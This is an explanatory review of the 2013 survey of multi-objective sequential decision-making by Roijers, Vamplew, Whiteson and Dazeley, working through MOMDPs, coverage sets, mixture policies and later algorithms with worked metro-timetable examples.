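# The 2013 "Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making" by Roijers, Vamplew, Whiteson and Dazeley

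## Decisions with several objectives, and when a single reward will not do

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* reviews research on planning and learning in problems where each decision leads on to the next and the user has more than one objective. Diederik Roijers and Shimon Whiteson of the University of Amsterdam wrote it with Peter Vamplew and Richard Dazeley of the University of Ballarat in Australia, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published it in October 2013. Problems with several objectives are common. For example, a traffic control system should keep delays short and still let many vehicles through, and an autonomous car should save its passengers time without burning too much fuel.

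By 2013 researchers had produced many algorithms for sequential decision problems with several objectives, but Roijers and colleagues found the growing literature fragmented. They complained that few papers explained why a problem needed a multi-objective method at all, or which problems an engineer could convert to single-objective ones and solve with standard algorithms. Researchers also worked on different problems, often without stating their assumptions, so readers could not easily tell where a method applied. In response, Roijers and colleagues described three scenarios in which conversion to a single objective is "impossible, infeasible, or undesirable", and proposed a taxonomy of what counts as a solution.

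### Rewards, values and policies

The standard model of step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of starting in each state, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. For a metro line, the state might be the position of the trains and the crowds on the platforms, the actions might be to dispatch a train or hold it, and the reward might be minus the number of minutes passengers wait. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action.

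A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's actions. It is deterministic if it never randomises, and stationary if it depends only on the current state, not on the time or the past. To compare policies, one adds up the rewards they bring, usually as the discounted return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes immediately and as 8.1 if it comes two steps later. Since the outcome of an action may be uncertain, the value of a policy is its expected return. A value function gives this value for each starting state.

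Because the return is a sum, it splits neatly into the next reward and everything after it. The Bellman equation, on which most standard algorithms rest, uses this split to define the best value attainable from a state s:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) · ( R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) )

Here T is the transition probability, R is the reward, and the sum runs over all possible next states s′. An algorithm can start from rough guesses of V, put them into the right-hand side, and repeat until the values converge.

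A theorem central to the survey's argument is that every single-objective MDP with additive returns and an infinite horizon has an optimal policy that is both deterministic and stationary. The older survey *Reinforcement Learning* credits this result to Richard Bellman's 1957 work. The same policy is best from every starting state, which is not obvious beforehand, as *A Tutorial Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out. Rewards already received add a fixed amount to the return whatever happens next, so they cannot change which action is best now. Randomising cannot help either, since the average of several actions' values never exceeds the value of the best one. An engineer with such a problem can therefore ignore policies that depend on time or past events, or that choose actions at random.

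A multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP) is an MDP in which each step yields a vector of rewards, with one number per objective. The value of a policy is therefore also a vector. Suppose three policies for the metro have the values (8, 2), (5, 6) and (4, 1), where the first number measures punctuality and the second measures energy saved. The third policy is worse than each of the others on both objectives. The first two can't be ranked from these numbers alone, because one is more punctual and the other saves more energy. This is called a partial ordering, because only some pairs can be ranked. With a single objective, any two policies that start from the same state can be compared, because each value is a single number. With several objectives, "optimal" has no meaning until somebody adds information about how the objectives trade off.

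Some models treat additional objectives as constraints, for instance by maximising punctuality while keeping energy use under a limit. Roijers and colleagues set these aside as a different kind of problem, because any policy that breaks a constraint ranks below every policy that meets them all.

### The reward hypothesis

Some researchers doubted that the vectors were needed. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, stated this view most directly in his reward hypothesis, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) traces back to 2004. The hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be described as maximising the expected value of "the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", where a scalar is a single number. This claim covers the metro as well as the financial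 trader whose only goal is money.

Roijers and colleagues take Sutton's hypothesis to imply that an engineer can always convert a problem with several objectives into a single-objective MDP with additive returns. This reading accepts that problems with several objectives exist. They break the conversion into two steps. The engineer first chooses a scalarization function f, with weights w as its parameters, which turns a value vector into one number measuring how good it is for the user. (Later papers mostly call f a utility function.) The engineer must then construct a single-objective MDP in which, for every policy and every state, the expected sum of ordinary rewards equals the number that f assigns to the policy's value vector in that state.

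When f is a weighted sum and the weights are known, both steps are easy. Suppose both weights are 0.5 and a policy earns (0, 3) and then (3, 0), without discounting. Weighting each reward vector gives 1.5 and 1.5, which add up to 3. Weighting the total, (3, 3), also gives 3. One can therefore replace every reward vector with its weighted sum at the outset and treat the problem as having a single objective.

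Roijers and colleagues partly agree with Sutton's reward hypothesis. They assume that before anyone executes a policy, somebody reduces its value vector to a single utility, even if only in the user's head. They disagree with him about whether an engineer can write down the function for doing this before planning starts, and whether standard algorithms can then handle it. Bowling and colleagues later worked out which axioms preferences must satisfy for the hypothesis to hold, and Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, identified a condition under which no scalar reward can represent an agent's preferences.

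### Weights that arrive too late

In the *unknown weights scenario*, the first step of the conversion fails because the weights are not known when the plan is made. Roijers and colleagues imagine a public transport system that should reduce both travel times and pollution. Both can be measured in money, since economists put a price on the working time that commuters lose and the operator pays for pollution with credits. But the price of credits on the open market changes constantly. If the system is complicated, computing a new plan every day may take too long.

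The planner can solve this by preparing for all prices in advance. Suppose policy A costs €100,000 a day in lost time and uses 50 credits, while policy B costs €130,000 and uses 20. Policy A is cheaper when a credit costs less than €1,000, and policy B is cheaper above that price. Policy C, at €125,000 and 40 credits, is never the cheapest, so the planner can discard it. Each morning the operator looks up the price and picks A or B.

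The work thus has three phases. In the planning or learning phase, an algorithm computes a set of policies, using a model of the problem if it has one and trial and error if it does not. In the selection phase, someone or something picks one policy from the set, and in the execution phase the agent follows it. The first phase takes more computation than finding a single policy for one known price, but it happens only once, when computing power is available. Selection is trivial because the weights are known by then. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) still uses the same kind of example, with fluctuating commodity prices.

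This sequence assumes that planning ends before execution begins. When planning and execution alternate, Roijers and colleagues prefer to call the weights dynamic, because the agent has seen all past weights but may have to plan its next move before it learns the next weights.

### Weights that nobody can state

The *decision support scenario* also fails at the first step, and waiting does not help. Economists may be unable to say what an hour of commuting costs. Or a new train line would make the network more efficient but spoil a beautiful view, and the designer cannot put a number on the loss of beauty. This step is even harder when the designer is a committee or a legislature whose members have different preferences and agendas. The algorithm again computes a set of policies, using any available assumptions about f and w, but this time people inspect the set and choose a policy without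 stating the weights that their choice implies.

Roijers and colleagues raise the objection that one can price the view by measuring how far house prices fall in the neighbourhoods that lose it. Economists have done much the same. Yu and Chai, in *Obstruction of View and Its Impact on Residential Apartment Prices*, studied two neighbouring condominiums in Singapore, only one of which stood to lose its sea view to a new development. They built a price index for each from 1,214 sales between 1995 and 2003. The obstruction lowered prices in the affected building by around 8% in the long run, starting in the quarter when construction began, but had no significant effect on prices in the other building.

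So the number exists and a planner could use it, but it measures what buyers will pay for a flat. It leaves out everybody who enjoyed the view from the street, and a divided committee would still have to agree that property prices are the right measure of beauty.

Roijers and colleagues also argue that choosing weights in advance means weighing hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing among real alternatives. The councillor has to decide how many minutes of travel time a view is worth in general, before seeing any route on a map. To support this argument, they appeal to decision analysis, the applied study of how to make hard choices, where analysts usually present the alternatives first and ask for preferences afterwards.

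Two papers support the psychological half of this. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, by the decision analyst Ralph Keeney (2002), lists twelve mistakes people frequently make when stating how much of one objective should make up for a loss on another. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?*, by Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023), cites research suggesting that people often work out their preferences only when they choose. If that is right, a weight elicited beforehand may not reflect a stable preference.

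But not all decision analysts recommend starting with the alternatives. Keeney considers explicit trade-offs essential to good decisions, even though people make mistakes in them, but in *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review) he calls listing alternatives before values "backward". His principle is "values first", partly because people think of better alternatives when they know what they care about. The conflict with the survey is limited, since the designer of an MOMDP must already name the objectives before any planning starts. Still, Keeney's view weakens the claim that the survey's order of work is simply what decision analysis teaches.

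Choosing from a set of solutions can also be hard in practice. Osika and colleagues, Roijers among them, note that a problem with five objectives can yield hundreds of candidate solutions, and that three or four objectives are enough to overwhelm the person choosing. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, call the selection step "far from trivial" and describe a program they built to help with it. The program shows the user one new option at a time, and the user says how it compares with earlier ones. Each answer updates an estimate of the user's utility function, which the program uses to select the next option.

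They tried it with the city of Amsterdam on one of its busiest traffic areas. A simulator had scored 256 settings of the traffic controls on 11 objectives that covered delays and queue lengths. The researchers removed every setting that another one matched or beat on all objectives, which left 75 for two municipal experts to search with the tool. When the experts ranked options, they needed 8 and 12 queries, took under seven minutes each, and arrived at the same setting. When they only compared options two at a time, they arrived at different settings.

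The Amsterdam trial is encouraging for the decision support scenario because both experts reached a choice they were satisfied with, and neither had to supply eleven weights. But it involved only two people, with no independent measure of whether they chose well and no comparison group that stated weights in advance. The survey's central claim that real alternatives are easier to judge than hypothetical trade-offs is plausible, but the trial did not test it.

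### Known weights and a sum that goes wrong

In the *known weights scenario*, the user's function f and its weights are available from the start. There is no selection phase, and the algorithm returns one policy. Only the second step of the conversion causes trouble, and only when f is nonlinear, meaning that it is not a weighted sum.

Roijers and colleagues illustrate this with the Tchebycheff function, which scores a value vector by how far it falls short of an optimistic reference point p:

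f(V) = −maxᵢ wᵢ|pᵢ − Vᵢ| − ε Σ wᵢ|pᵢ − Vᵢ|

The first term penalises the largest weighted shortfall on any single objective. The second adds a small penalty for all the shortfalls together, scaled by a tiny positive number ε, so that progress towards the reference point on any objective always improves the function's value. A user with this function cares mostly about the objective with the largest weighted shortfall.

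Suppose the reference point is (3, 3), the weights are 0.5 each, and ε = 0.01, and the agent again receives (0, 3) followed by (3, 0) with no discounting. The total is (3, 3), which equals the reference point, so its utility is 0. Converting the problem to an ordinary MDP would require applying the function to each reward separately. The vector (0, 3) falls short by 3 on the first objective, which gives −1.5 for the largest weighted shortfall and −0.015 for the small extra penalty, or −1.515 in total. The vector (3, 0) scores the same, so the two add up to −3.03 instead of the correct value of 0.

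The step-by-step calculation can change the ranking of policies. Subtracting the reference point twice does not explain this, because it would shift every two-step policy by the same amount. Consider a second policy that earns (1, 1) twice. Its total of (2, 2) has a utility of −0.51, so the user prefers the first policy. Step by step, however, the second policy scores −1.02 twice, or −2.04, which beats the first policy's −3.03. An algorithm that maximised the sum of the scalarized rewards would choose the wrong policy.

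The reason is that what the user needs next depends on the rewards the agent has already received. After (0, 3) the user needs more of the first objective, and after (3, 0) more of the second, even if the agent is in the same state both times. Because past rewards no longer drop out of the calculation, the Bellman equation does not hold.

An engineer can try to restore additivity by adding the rewards gathered so far to the state. The new reward for each step is the change in utility that the step brings, a construction that Bowling and colleagues also describe. Before the first step, the total reward is (0, 0) and the utility is −1.53. Receiving (0, 3) raises the utility by 0.015, and then receiving (3, 0) raises it by another 1.515, to 0. In this example, where nothing is random, the new rewards add up to the full gain in utility.

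The conversion multiplies the number of states. If the running total for each of two objectives can be any whole number from 0 to 100, every original state becomes 10,201 augmented ones, and a problem with 1,000 states grows to more than ten million. Roijers and colleagues therefore classed the conversion as undesirable in this scenario, whereas they had called it impossible when the weights are unknown. The alternative is to keep the vectors and use a method designed for them. Such a method has to search more widely than a single-objective algorithm, because the best policy under a nonlinear f may need to change its behaviour over time or choose at random.

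## The taxonomy: which set of policies counts as a solution

An algorithm that plans before the weights are known has to return a set of policies. If the set is too small, it will lack the best policy for some users. If it is too large, it may take too long to compute, and the person choosing has more policies to look through. Roijers and colleagues built their taxonomy to work out which policies the set needs.

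### Assuming the solution or deriving it

Many researchers took the solution to be the Pareto front, the set of policies for which no other policy is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Roijers and colleagues call this the axiomatic approach, and cite a 2013 survey of multi-objective reinforcement learning by Liu, Xu and Hu as an example. It appeals because nobody has to find out beforehand what the user wants. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) adds that weights are hard to set when objectives have different scales, because an objective with large numbers can dominate the weighted sum even if its weight is small. The approach is still common. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) describes the front as the complete solution to an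 MOMDP.

Roijers and colleagues prefer a utility-based approach, which derives the solution set from what is known about the user. They count a problem as solved when the solution set contains a best policy for every scalarization function the user might have. Sometimes that set is the Pareto front, and then the derivation justifies using it, but often a much smaller set is enough. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* adds that the axiomatic approach makes it hard to use knowledge about the user, so an algorithm may spend much of its time on policies the user would never choose.

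Three factors determine which policies count as a solution. The first is whether the user needs a single policy, as when the weights are known, or several, as in the other two scenarios. The second is whether the utility function is a weighted sum or merely monotonically increasing, meaning that it never falls when one objective improves and none gets worse. The third is whether the user accepts policies that choose actions at random.

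### Coverage sets for weighted sums

Suppose a metro operator must choose one of five timetables each morning and cannot switch during the day. Their average values for punctuality and energy saved are A = (10, 0), B = (0, 10), C = (7, 6), D = (8, 3) and E = (6, 5).

Let Π be the set of policies the user allows and V(π) the value vector of policy π. The *undominated set* contains every policy that is best for at least one choice of weights:

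U(Π) = {π ∈ Π : for some w, f(V(π), w) ≥ f(V(π′), w) for all π′ ∈ Π}

This set may include more policies than the user needs. If two timetables in the set had identical values, the operator would need only one of them. A *coverage set* is a subset of U(Π) that contains at least one best policy for every w. A problem has only one undominated set but may have several coverage sets. Membership can also depend on how likely the process is to start in each state.

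If f is a weighted sum, the utility of a policy is w · V(π) = w₁V₁(π) + w₂V₂(π) + …, with positive weights that add up to 1. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine, where the values are the expected kilos of each mineral and the weights are the prices per kilo, rescaled to add up to 1. The undominated set is then the *convex hull*:

CH(Π) = {π ∈ Π : for some w, w · V(π) ≥ w · V(π′) for all π′ ∈ Π}

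The term "convex hull" is narrower here than in geometry because it excludes points that aren't best for any positive weights. A *convex coverage set* (CCS) is a subset of the convex hull, CH(Π), that contains a policy with the highest weighted sum for every weight vector w.

To find the CCS for the metro, let w be the weight on punctuality. Timetable A scores 10w, B scores 10 − 10w, C scores 6 + w, and D scores 3 + 5w. B is best when w is below 4/11, C is best between 4/11 and 2/3, and A is best above 2/3. D overtakes C only when w exceeds 3/4, where A scores higher than both. E always scores one point less than C. The CCS is therefore A, B and C.

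### Coverage sets for other users

A weighted sum cannot express every sensible preference. The mine owner may prefer a site with some of each mineral to please different clients, even if the site has so little in total that no prices would make it the most profitable. Roijers and colleagues therefore also consider the case where they assume only that a user's utility is monotonically increasing. Without this assumption, an algorithm could not discard any policy, since a user might prefer less of everything.

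Under this assumption an algorithm can compare policies by *Pareto dominance*. Policy π dominates π′, written V(π) ≻ V(π′), if

Vᵢ(π) ≥ Vᵢ(π′) for every objective i, and Vᵢ(π) > Vᵢ(π′) for at least one

The *Pareto front* contains the policies that no other policy dominates:

PF(Π) = {π ∈ Π : there is no π′ ∈ Π with V(π′) ≻ V(π)}

A *Pareto coverage set* (PCS) is a subset of the front that contains, for every policy in Π, a policy that either dominates it or has the same values. In practice this means keeping one policy for each value vector on the front.

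C dominates E, the only case of dominance among the five timetables, so the Pareto front is A, B, C and D. D belongs to the PCS because some users want it. An operator who needs a punctuality of at least 8 and then wants to save as much energy as possible will choose D over A. So will a user with the Tchebycheff function, a reference point of (10, 10) and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, because the largest weighted shortfall is 1.6 for D, compared with 2 for A and 2.4 for C. Perny and Weng showed in 2010 that every policy on a Pareto front is best for some weights under this function. If utility is known only to be monotonically increasing, an algorithm therefore cannot drop any value vector from the front.

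Knowing more about the user's preferences can shrink the set considerably. Roijers and colleagues mention work by Perny, Weng, Goldsmith and Hanna that assumes fairness, meaning that for a given total the user prefers a smaller gap between two objectives. One then compares policies by their lowest value and their total instead of the two original values. Timetable C has a lowest value of 6 and a total of 13, both higher than those of the other four, so a user who cares about this kind of fairness needs only C. The set can also shrink if the user tolerates small losses. If the operator does not mind losing up to one point on each objective, C can replace D.

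The taxonomy combines the three factors into the six boxes below. Roijers and colleagues use a single box wherever the answer is the same with and without random choice.

| | One policy, deterministic only | One policy, random choice allowed | Several policies, deterministic only | Several policies, random choice allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weighted sum** | One deterministic stationary policy | The same | CCS of deterministic stationary policies | The same |
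| **Monotonically increasing utility** | One deterministic policy, possibly non-stationary | One mixture of deterministic stationary policies | PCS of deterministic policies, including non-stationary ones | CCS of deterministic stationary policies |

### Why weighted sums need only simple policies

The top row of the table follows from the theorem that an ordinary MDP always has an optimal deterministic stationary policy. For a user with weights w, replacing each reward vector with its weighted sum gives such an MDP and leaves the utility of every policy unchanged:

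w · E[Σ γᵏ rₖ₊₁] = E[Σ γᵏ (w · rₖ₊₁)]

So for any weights w, a policy that randomises or changes over time cannot beat the best deterministic stationary policy. Taking one of these best policies for each w gives a CCS for all policies. In a finite problem with n states and m actions, this CCS is finite because there are only mⁿ deterministic stationary policies.

### White's example

The bottom row is harder because the theorem no longer applies. Roijers and colleagues show this with an example adapted from a 1982 paper by D. J. White. It has one state and three actions, a₁, a₂ and a₃, with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so always taking a₁ is worth (30, 0), always taking a₂ (0, 30), and always taking a₃ (10, 10). These are the only deterministic stationary policies, and none dominates another.

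An agent that alternates between a₁ and a₂, starting with a₁, earns 3 on the first objective at every other step, which is worth 3/(1 − γ²), or about 15.8. It earns 3 on the second objective one step later each time, which is worth 3γ/(1 − γ²), or about 14.2. This non-stationary policy therefore dominates always taking a₃.

Whether this works depends on the discount factor. On the first objective, alternating always does better, because 3/(1 − γ²) > 1/(1 − γ) simplifies to 3 > 1 + γ. On the second, it does better only when 3γ/(1 − γ²) > 1/(1 − γ), which simplifies to 3γ > 1 + γ, or γ > 0.5. The survey gives the same threshold, although alternating still dominates at exactly 0.5, with returns of (4, 2) compared with (2, 2).

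The threshold applies only to strict alternation. An agent that takes a₁ once and a₂ from then on gets (3, 3γ/(1 − γ)). At γ = 0.4 this is (3, 2), while always taking a₃ gives about (1.7, 1.7). Some non-stationary policy dominates always taking a₃ whenever γ is at least 1/3. If γ is lower, rewards after the first step are discounted too heavily for any policy to do so.

If the user rules out random choice, the algorithm must therefore also search non-stationary policies. It also cannot store a policy in the usual way, by keeping a value for each state and always picking the action that looks best. White's example has only one state, so an agent that chose this way would take the same action forever.

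White's paper also extended the Bellman equations to vector rewards for finite-horizon problems. Mifrani (2023), in *A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension*, showed that White's assumptions do not guarantee that this extension is valid. The one-state example does not depend on those equations.

### Mixing policies

A mixture policy is a simpler way to beat a₃ if the user accepts random choice. It draws one of several deterministic policies at the start and follows it throughout. If the agent commits to a₁ with probability p and otherwise to a₂, the value is (30p, 30(1 − p)). An even chance gives (15, 15), which dominates (10, 10), and p ≈ 0.526 gives the same value as alternating. The even mixture also beats a₃ at every discount factor, since it earns an average of 1.5 per step on each objective.

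Roijers and colleagues credit this idea to a 2009 paper that Vamplew and Dazeley, who also co-wrote the survey, wrote with Barker and Kelarev. The survey uses the idea to show that mixtures of the policies in a CCS form a PCS for all policies, including those that randomise or change over time. The metro timetables illustrate the proof.

The value of a mixture is the average of the values of its parts, weighted by their probabilities. If the operator draws A with probability one third and C with probability two thirds, the mixture's value is (8, 4), which dominates D = (8, 3), so the operator who needed a punctuality of 8 can now do better than D. On a graph, mixtures of B and C fill the straight line between their two points, as do mixtures of C and A. Every value below these lines, such as that of D or E, is dominated by a mixture. The parts must be neighbours for the mixture to lie on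 these lines. An even mixture of A and B, for example, gives only (5, 5), which C dominates.

No policy lies above the lines. For example, a policy with the value (8, 5) would score 7 with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, while A and C, the best deterministic stationary policies for those weights, score only 6⅔. No policy of any kind can beat the best deterministic stationary policy on a weighted sum, so no policy can have the value (8, 5).

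Although the Pareto front was the most common solution concept in the field, a PCS is necessary in only one of the six boxes, where the user wants several policies, accepts only deterministic ones, and may have a nonlinear utility function. In the other boxes that require several policies, a CCS of deterministic stationary policies is enough. Roijers and colleagues had not seen this conclusion stated before.

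Kazuyoshi Wakuta had reached the result for random policies by having the agent randomise its actions at every step, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, instead of drawing a policy once at the start. Wakuta (1999), in *A note on the structure of value spaces*, proved that if the values of deterministic stationary policies generate a face of the set of reachable values, such a randomisation can attain any point on that face. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, later proved that the values reachable by stationary random policies form a convex set, so any average of two reachable values is also reachable. They presented this as correcting a long-held belief that the set is irregular, and cited the survey among the examples. But the survey cites Wakuta's proof, and Lu and colleagues note that convexity also follows from older work on constrained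 MDPs.

Luo and Pappas have since put a limit on how many policies a mixture needs. They study problems where each objective is a long-run average cost per step instead of a discounted sum. They assume finitely many states and actions, and that under any stationary policy the system settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting. With K objectives and a strictly increasing scalarization function, they prove that a mixture of at most K deterministic policies is optimal. The reachable values form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are the values of deterministic policies. The best value lies on a face of at most K − 1 dimensions, and by Carathéodory's theorem, any point on such a face is a weighted average of at most K of its corners. With two objectives, for example, the best value lies on an edge, so two policies are enough.

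Roijers and colleagues write that the mixtures can be "easily constructed" from the CCS. This is true with two objectives, because one only has to join neighbouring points. Li and colleagues point out that with three or more, one cannot tell from the corners alone which of them share a face, and working this out takes considerable effort.

Trying different weights does not help a user find a particular mixture either. In the metro example, A, C and all their mixtures tie at w = 2/3, and no mixture of the two is best at any other weight, so a user who wants (8, 4) has to ask for that mixture explicitly. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, still use the survey's distinction between a CCS and a PCS, and observe that methods aimed at a CCS tend to concentrate on the corners in practice.

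### When mixing is not enough

Roijers and colleagues see no reason to exclude random policies in most applications, but say that choosing a patient's medical treatment by coin flip may be inappropriate. The *Practical Guide* adds the example of a dam, where a random policy with some chance of opening the gates and draining the reservoir would be unacceptable to the town below, however good its other outcomes are. In such cases the user needs a PCS of deterministic policies.

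The dam example also illustrates a more general limit of the proof, which concerns averages over many runs, while the town cares about what happens on one occasion. The mixture of A and C has an average punctuality of 8, but if each timetable performs the same way every day, punctuality is 10 on one day in three and 7 on the other two. An operator who needs at least 8 every day should still choose D. Later papers call these two criteria scalarized expected return (SER), which applies the utility function to the average, and expected scalarized return (ESR), which averages the utility of individual runs.

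How the agent randomises also affects the return from a single run. In White's example, a draw at the start yields either (30, 0) or (0, 30). Flipping a coin between a₁ and a₂ at every step has the same average of (15, 15), but each objective's return in a single run is typically within three or four points of 15.

Confusing the two criteria can lead to wrong conclusions about whether an agent should remember its past rewards. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, utility is the smaller of the two objective values. An agent arrives in a state having collected either (5, 0) or (3, 3), and can now add either (4, 4) or (0, 5). They conclude that it should add (0, 5) in the first case, for a total of (5, 5), and (4, 4) in the second, for (7, 7). They give no probabilities, but if the two histories are equally likely, the options compare as follows.

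| Policy | Average total | Utility of the average (SER) | Average utility of each run (ESR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always add (4, 4) | (8, 5.5) | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Always add (0, 5) | (4, 6.5) | 4 | 4 |
| Use the history as the survey recommends | (6, 6) | 6 | 6 |
| Ignore the history and pick either with equal chance | (6, 6) | 6 | 4.75 |
| Use the history the opposite way | (6, 6) | 6 | 3.5 |

For the utility of the average, only the overall share of each action matters. Picking at random does as well as using the reward history, and so does using the history in exactly the wrong way. The history helps only if the agent may not randomise, because a deterministic policy that ignores it gets at most 5.5. Roijers and colleagues suggest that random policies can also benefit from the history, but they define value as an average, and their own proof about mixtures shows that random policies can't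 benefit under that definition. Their suggestion is correct for the utility of single runs, where using the history gives 6 and no policy that ignores it, random or not, does better than 5.5.

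## Methods and gaps in 2013, and how the gaps were filled

Roijers and colleagues used their taxonomy to sort the existing algorithms, and found many for some kinds of problem and none for others. Planning algorithms, which start with a model of the problem, could compute most kinds of solution set, but learning algorithms, which start without a model, mostly produced one policy for one known set of weights.

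### Planning, learning and applications

For known nonlinear utility functions, Roijers and colleagues found planning methods for a few particular cases, such as the Tchebycheff function, but no general method. For weighted sums with unknown weights, White and Kim proposed in 1980 to treat the problem as if only one objective counted and the agent did not know which. The probability the agent gives to each objective then serves as its weight, so finding a plan for each possible belief also gives a plan for each possible weight vector. Existing solvers for problems with hidden information can compute these plans, but they do unnecessary work because they allow for clues about the true objective that never arrive.

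Planning for a Pareto coverage set of deterministic policies was harder. White's 1982 method repeatedly applied a vector version of the Bellman equation, but the number of undominated policies grew so fast that the method suited only small problems. Wiering and De Jong (2007) kept the number down by requiring a policy to take the same action whenever it returns to a state. This excludes the non-stationary policies needed in White's one-state example.

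Most work on learning assumed a weighted sum with known weights, although ordinary single-objective algorithms can handle that case. Many researchers still learned a separate value for each objective and applied the weights only when choosing an action. They reasoned that each objective may depend on only a few features of the state, which makes its value easier to learn.

Nearly all of these algorithms were model-free, meaning they learned values or policies without first estimating how the environment behaves. This surprised Roijers and colleagues, because estimating several reward functions is barely harder than estimating one, and an agent with a model can compute policies for any number of weights without gathering more data. The only work on model-based learning they knew of was by Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy.

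That work was also one of the best applications in the survey. Lizotte and colleagues used data from randomised drug trials to compute a set of treatment policies that trade symptom relief against side effects, and let a doctor choose among them for each patient. Other researchers had applied multi-objective methods to traffic lights, computer servers and robots, mostly in simulation. The most studied problem was when to release water from a dam that must generate power and prevent floods. In another simulation, a system called SAVES cut a commercial building's energy use by about 30% compared with manual control, without making its occupants less comfortable.

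### Convex hull value iteration

Barrett and Narayanan's convex hull value iteration, published in 2008, shows how an algorithm can plan for all weights at once. Ordinary value iteration stores one number for each state and action, the best return that can follow. Barrett and Narayanan's algorithm stores a set of vectors instead, one for each way of continuing that is best for some weights. It updates the sets with a version of the Bellman equation:

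Q(s, a) ← Σ T(s, a, s′) · ( R(s, a, s′) + γ · hull of all Q(s′, a′) )

Here "hull" means keeping only the vectors that are best for at least one choice of weights, and adding two sets means adding every vector in one to every vector in the other.

Suppose that holding a metro train earns (0, 1) for punctuality and energy, and leads with equal probability to a quiet platform or a crowded one. From the quiet platform the agent can go on to earn (4, 0), (0, 4) or (1, 1), and from the crowded one (6, 0) or (2, 2). Without discounting, the update has four steps:

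1. Drop (1, 1) at the quiet platform, because for any weights one of the other two vectors scores at least 2.
2. Average each remaining vector from the quiet platform with each one from the crowded platform. This gives (5, 0), (3, 1), (3, 2) and (1, 3).
3. Add the immediate reward, to get (5, 1), (3, 2), (3, 3) and (1, 4).
4. Drop (3, 2), because (3, 3) is better. Each of the other three is best for some weights.

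No user with fixed weights would want the plan whose vector was dropped in the last step. Choosing (4, 0) at the quiet platform makes sense only if punctuality's weight is at least 1/2, and choosing (2, 2) at the crowded platform makes sense only if that weight is at most 1/3.

The algorithm repeats this for every state and action until the sets stop changing. Once the weights are known, the agent takes the action in each state whose stored vector has the highest weighted sum. The sets can become large, so two groups that turned the method into a learning algorithm had to delete vectors that contributed little or lay close to others.

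### Covering every weight with a few runs

A simpler approach is to run a single-objective algorithm repeatedly with different weights. But there are infinitely many possible weights, and a user's weights may fall between those tried. Roijers and colleagues thought finitely many runs might be enough to guarantee a convex coverage set (CCS), but wrote that this "would be a nontrivial result".

Roijers developed such a method, now called Optimistic Linear Support, with Whiteson and Frans Oliehoek. Kubo and colleagues cite the three researchers' 2014 paper on linear support as an example of how planners compute a CCS. The five metro timetables, A = (10, 0), B = (0, 10), C = (7, 6), D = (8, 3) and E = (6, 5), can illustrate the method if we assume that the planner does not know them in advance and can only use a solver to find the best timetable at a given weight.

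| Run | Weight on punctuality | Best score among timetables already found | Solver's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | A, scoring 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | B, scoring 10 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 5 | C, scoring 6.5 |
| 4 | 4/11 | 6.36 | Nothing better |
| 5 | 2/3 | 6.67 | Nothing better |

After the two extreme weights, the algorithm tries the weight at which A and B tie, and finds C. C ties with B at 4/11 and with A at 2/3. The solver finds no improvement at either weight, so the algorithm stops with A, B and C, without finding D or E.

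Five runs are enough because each timetable's score is a straight line when plotted against the weight. The best attainable score at each weight is the highest of these lines, so it forms a convex curve, which never rises above a straight line between two of its points. Between neighbouring weights in the table, the best score found so far follows such a line, and the solver has confirmed that it is the best attainable at both ends, so no undiscovered timetable can score higher in between.

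The same reasoning explains the word "optimistic". After the third run, the straight lines between the confirmed scores limit the possible gain to 1.09 at 4/11 and 1 at 2/3, so the algorithm tries 4/11 first. A planner who stopped then would know that no user could lose more than 1.09 points.

The guarantee depends on a solver that finds the true optimum, and learning algorithms often don't find it. More objectives also mean more ties to check. Roijers and colleagues had listed problems with many objectives as a separate gap, because the number of undominated solutions typically grows exponentially with the number of objectives. Their example was a jet engine controller with eight objectives.

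### Learning a Pareto front

Roijers and colleagues knew of no method that used value functions to learn several policies for users with nonlinear utility. Replacing the convex hull computation in Barrett and Narayanan's algorithm with a test for Pareto dominance is not enough, because the policies may have to be non-stationary.

Kristof Van Moffaert and Ann Nowé filled this gap in 2014 with Pareto Q-learning. For each state and action, the algorithm stores the average immediate reward separately from a set of undominated vectors for the rewards that can follow. To carry out a learned policy, the agent keeps a target vector and updates it after each action, so it can act differently in the same state when the target has changed. In White's example with a discount factor of 0.9, the target might be (3, 27), which the agent can reach by taking a₁ once and a₂ from then on. It takes a₁, subtracts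 the reward of (3, 0) and divides the remainder by 0.9, which leaves a new target of (0, 30). The agent reaches this target by taking a₂ repeatedly, and the target stays the same each time.

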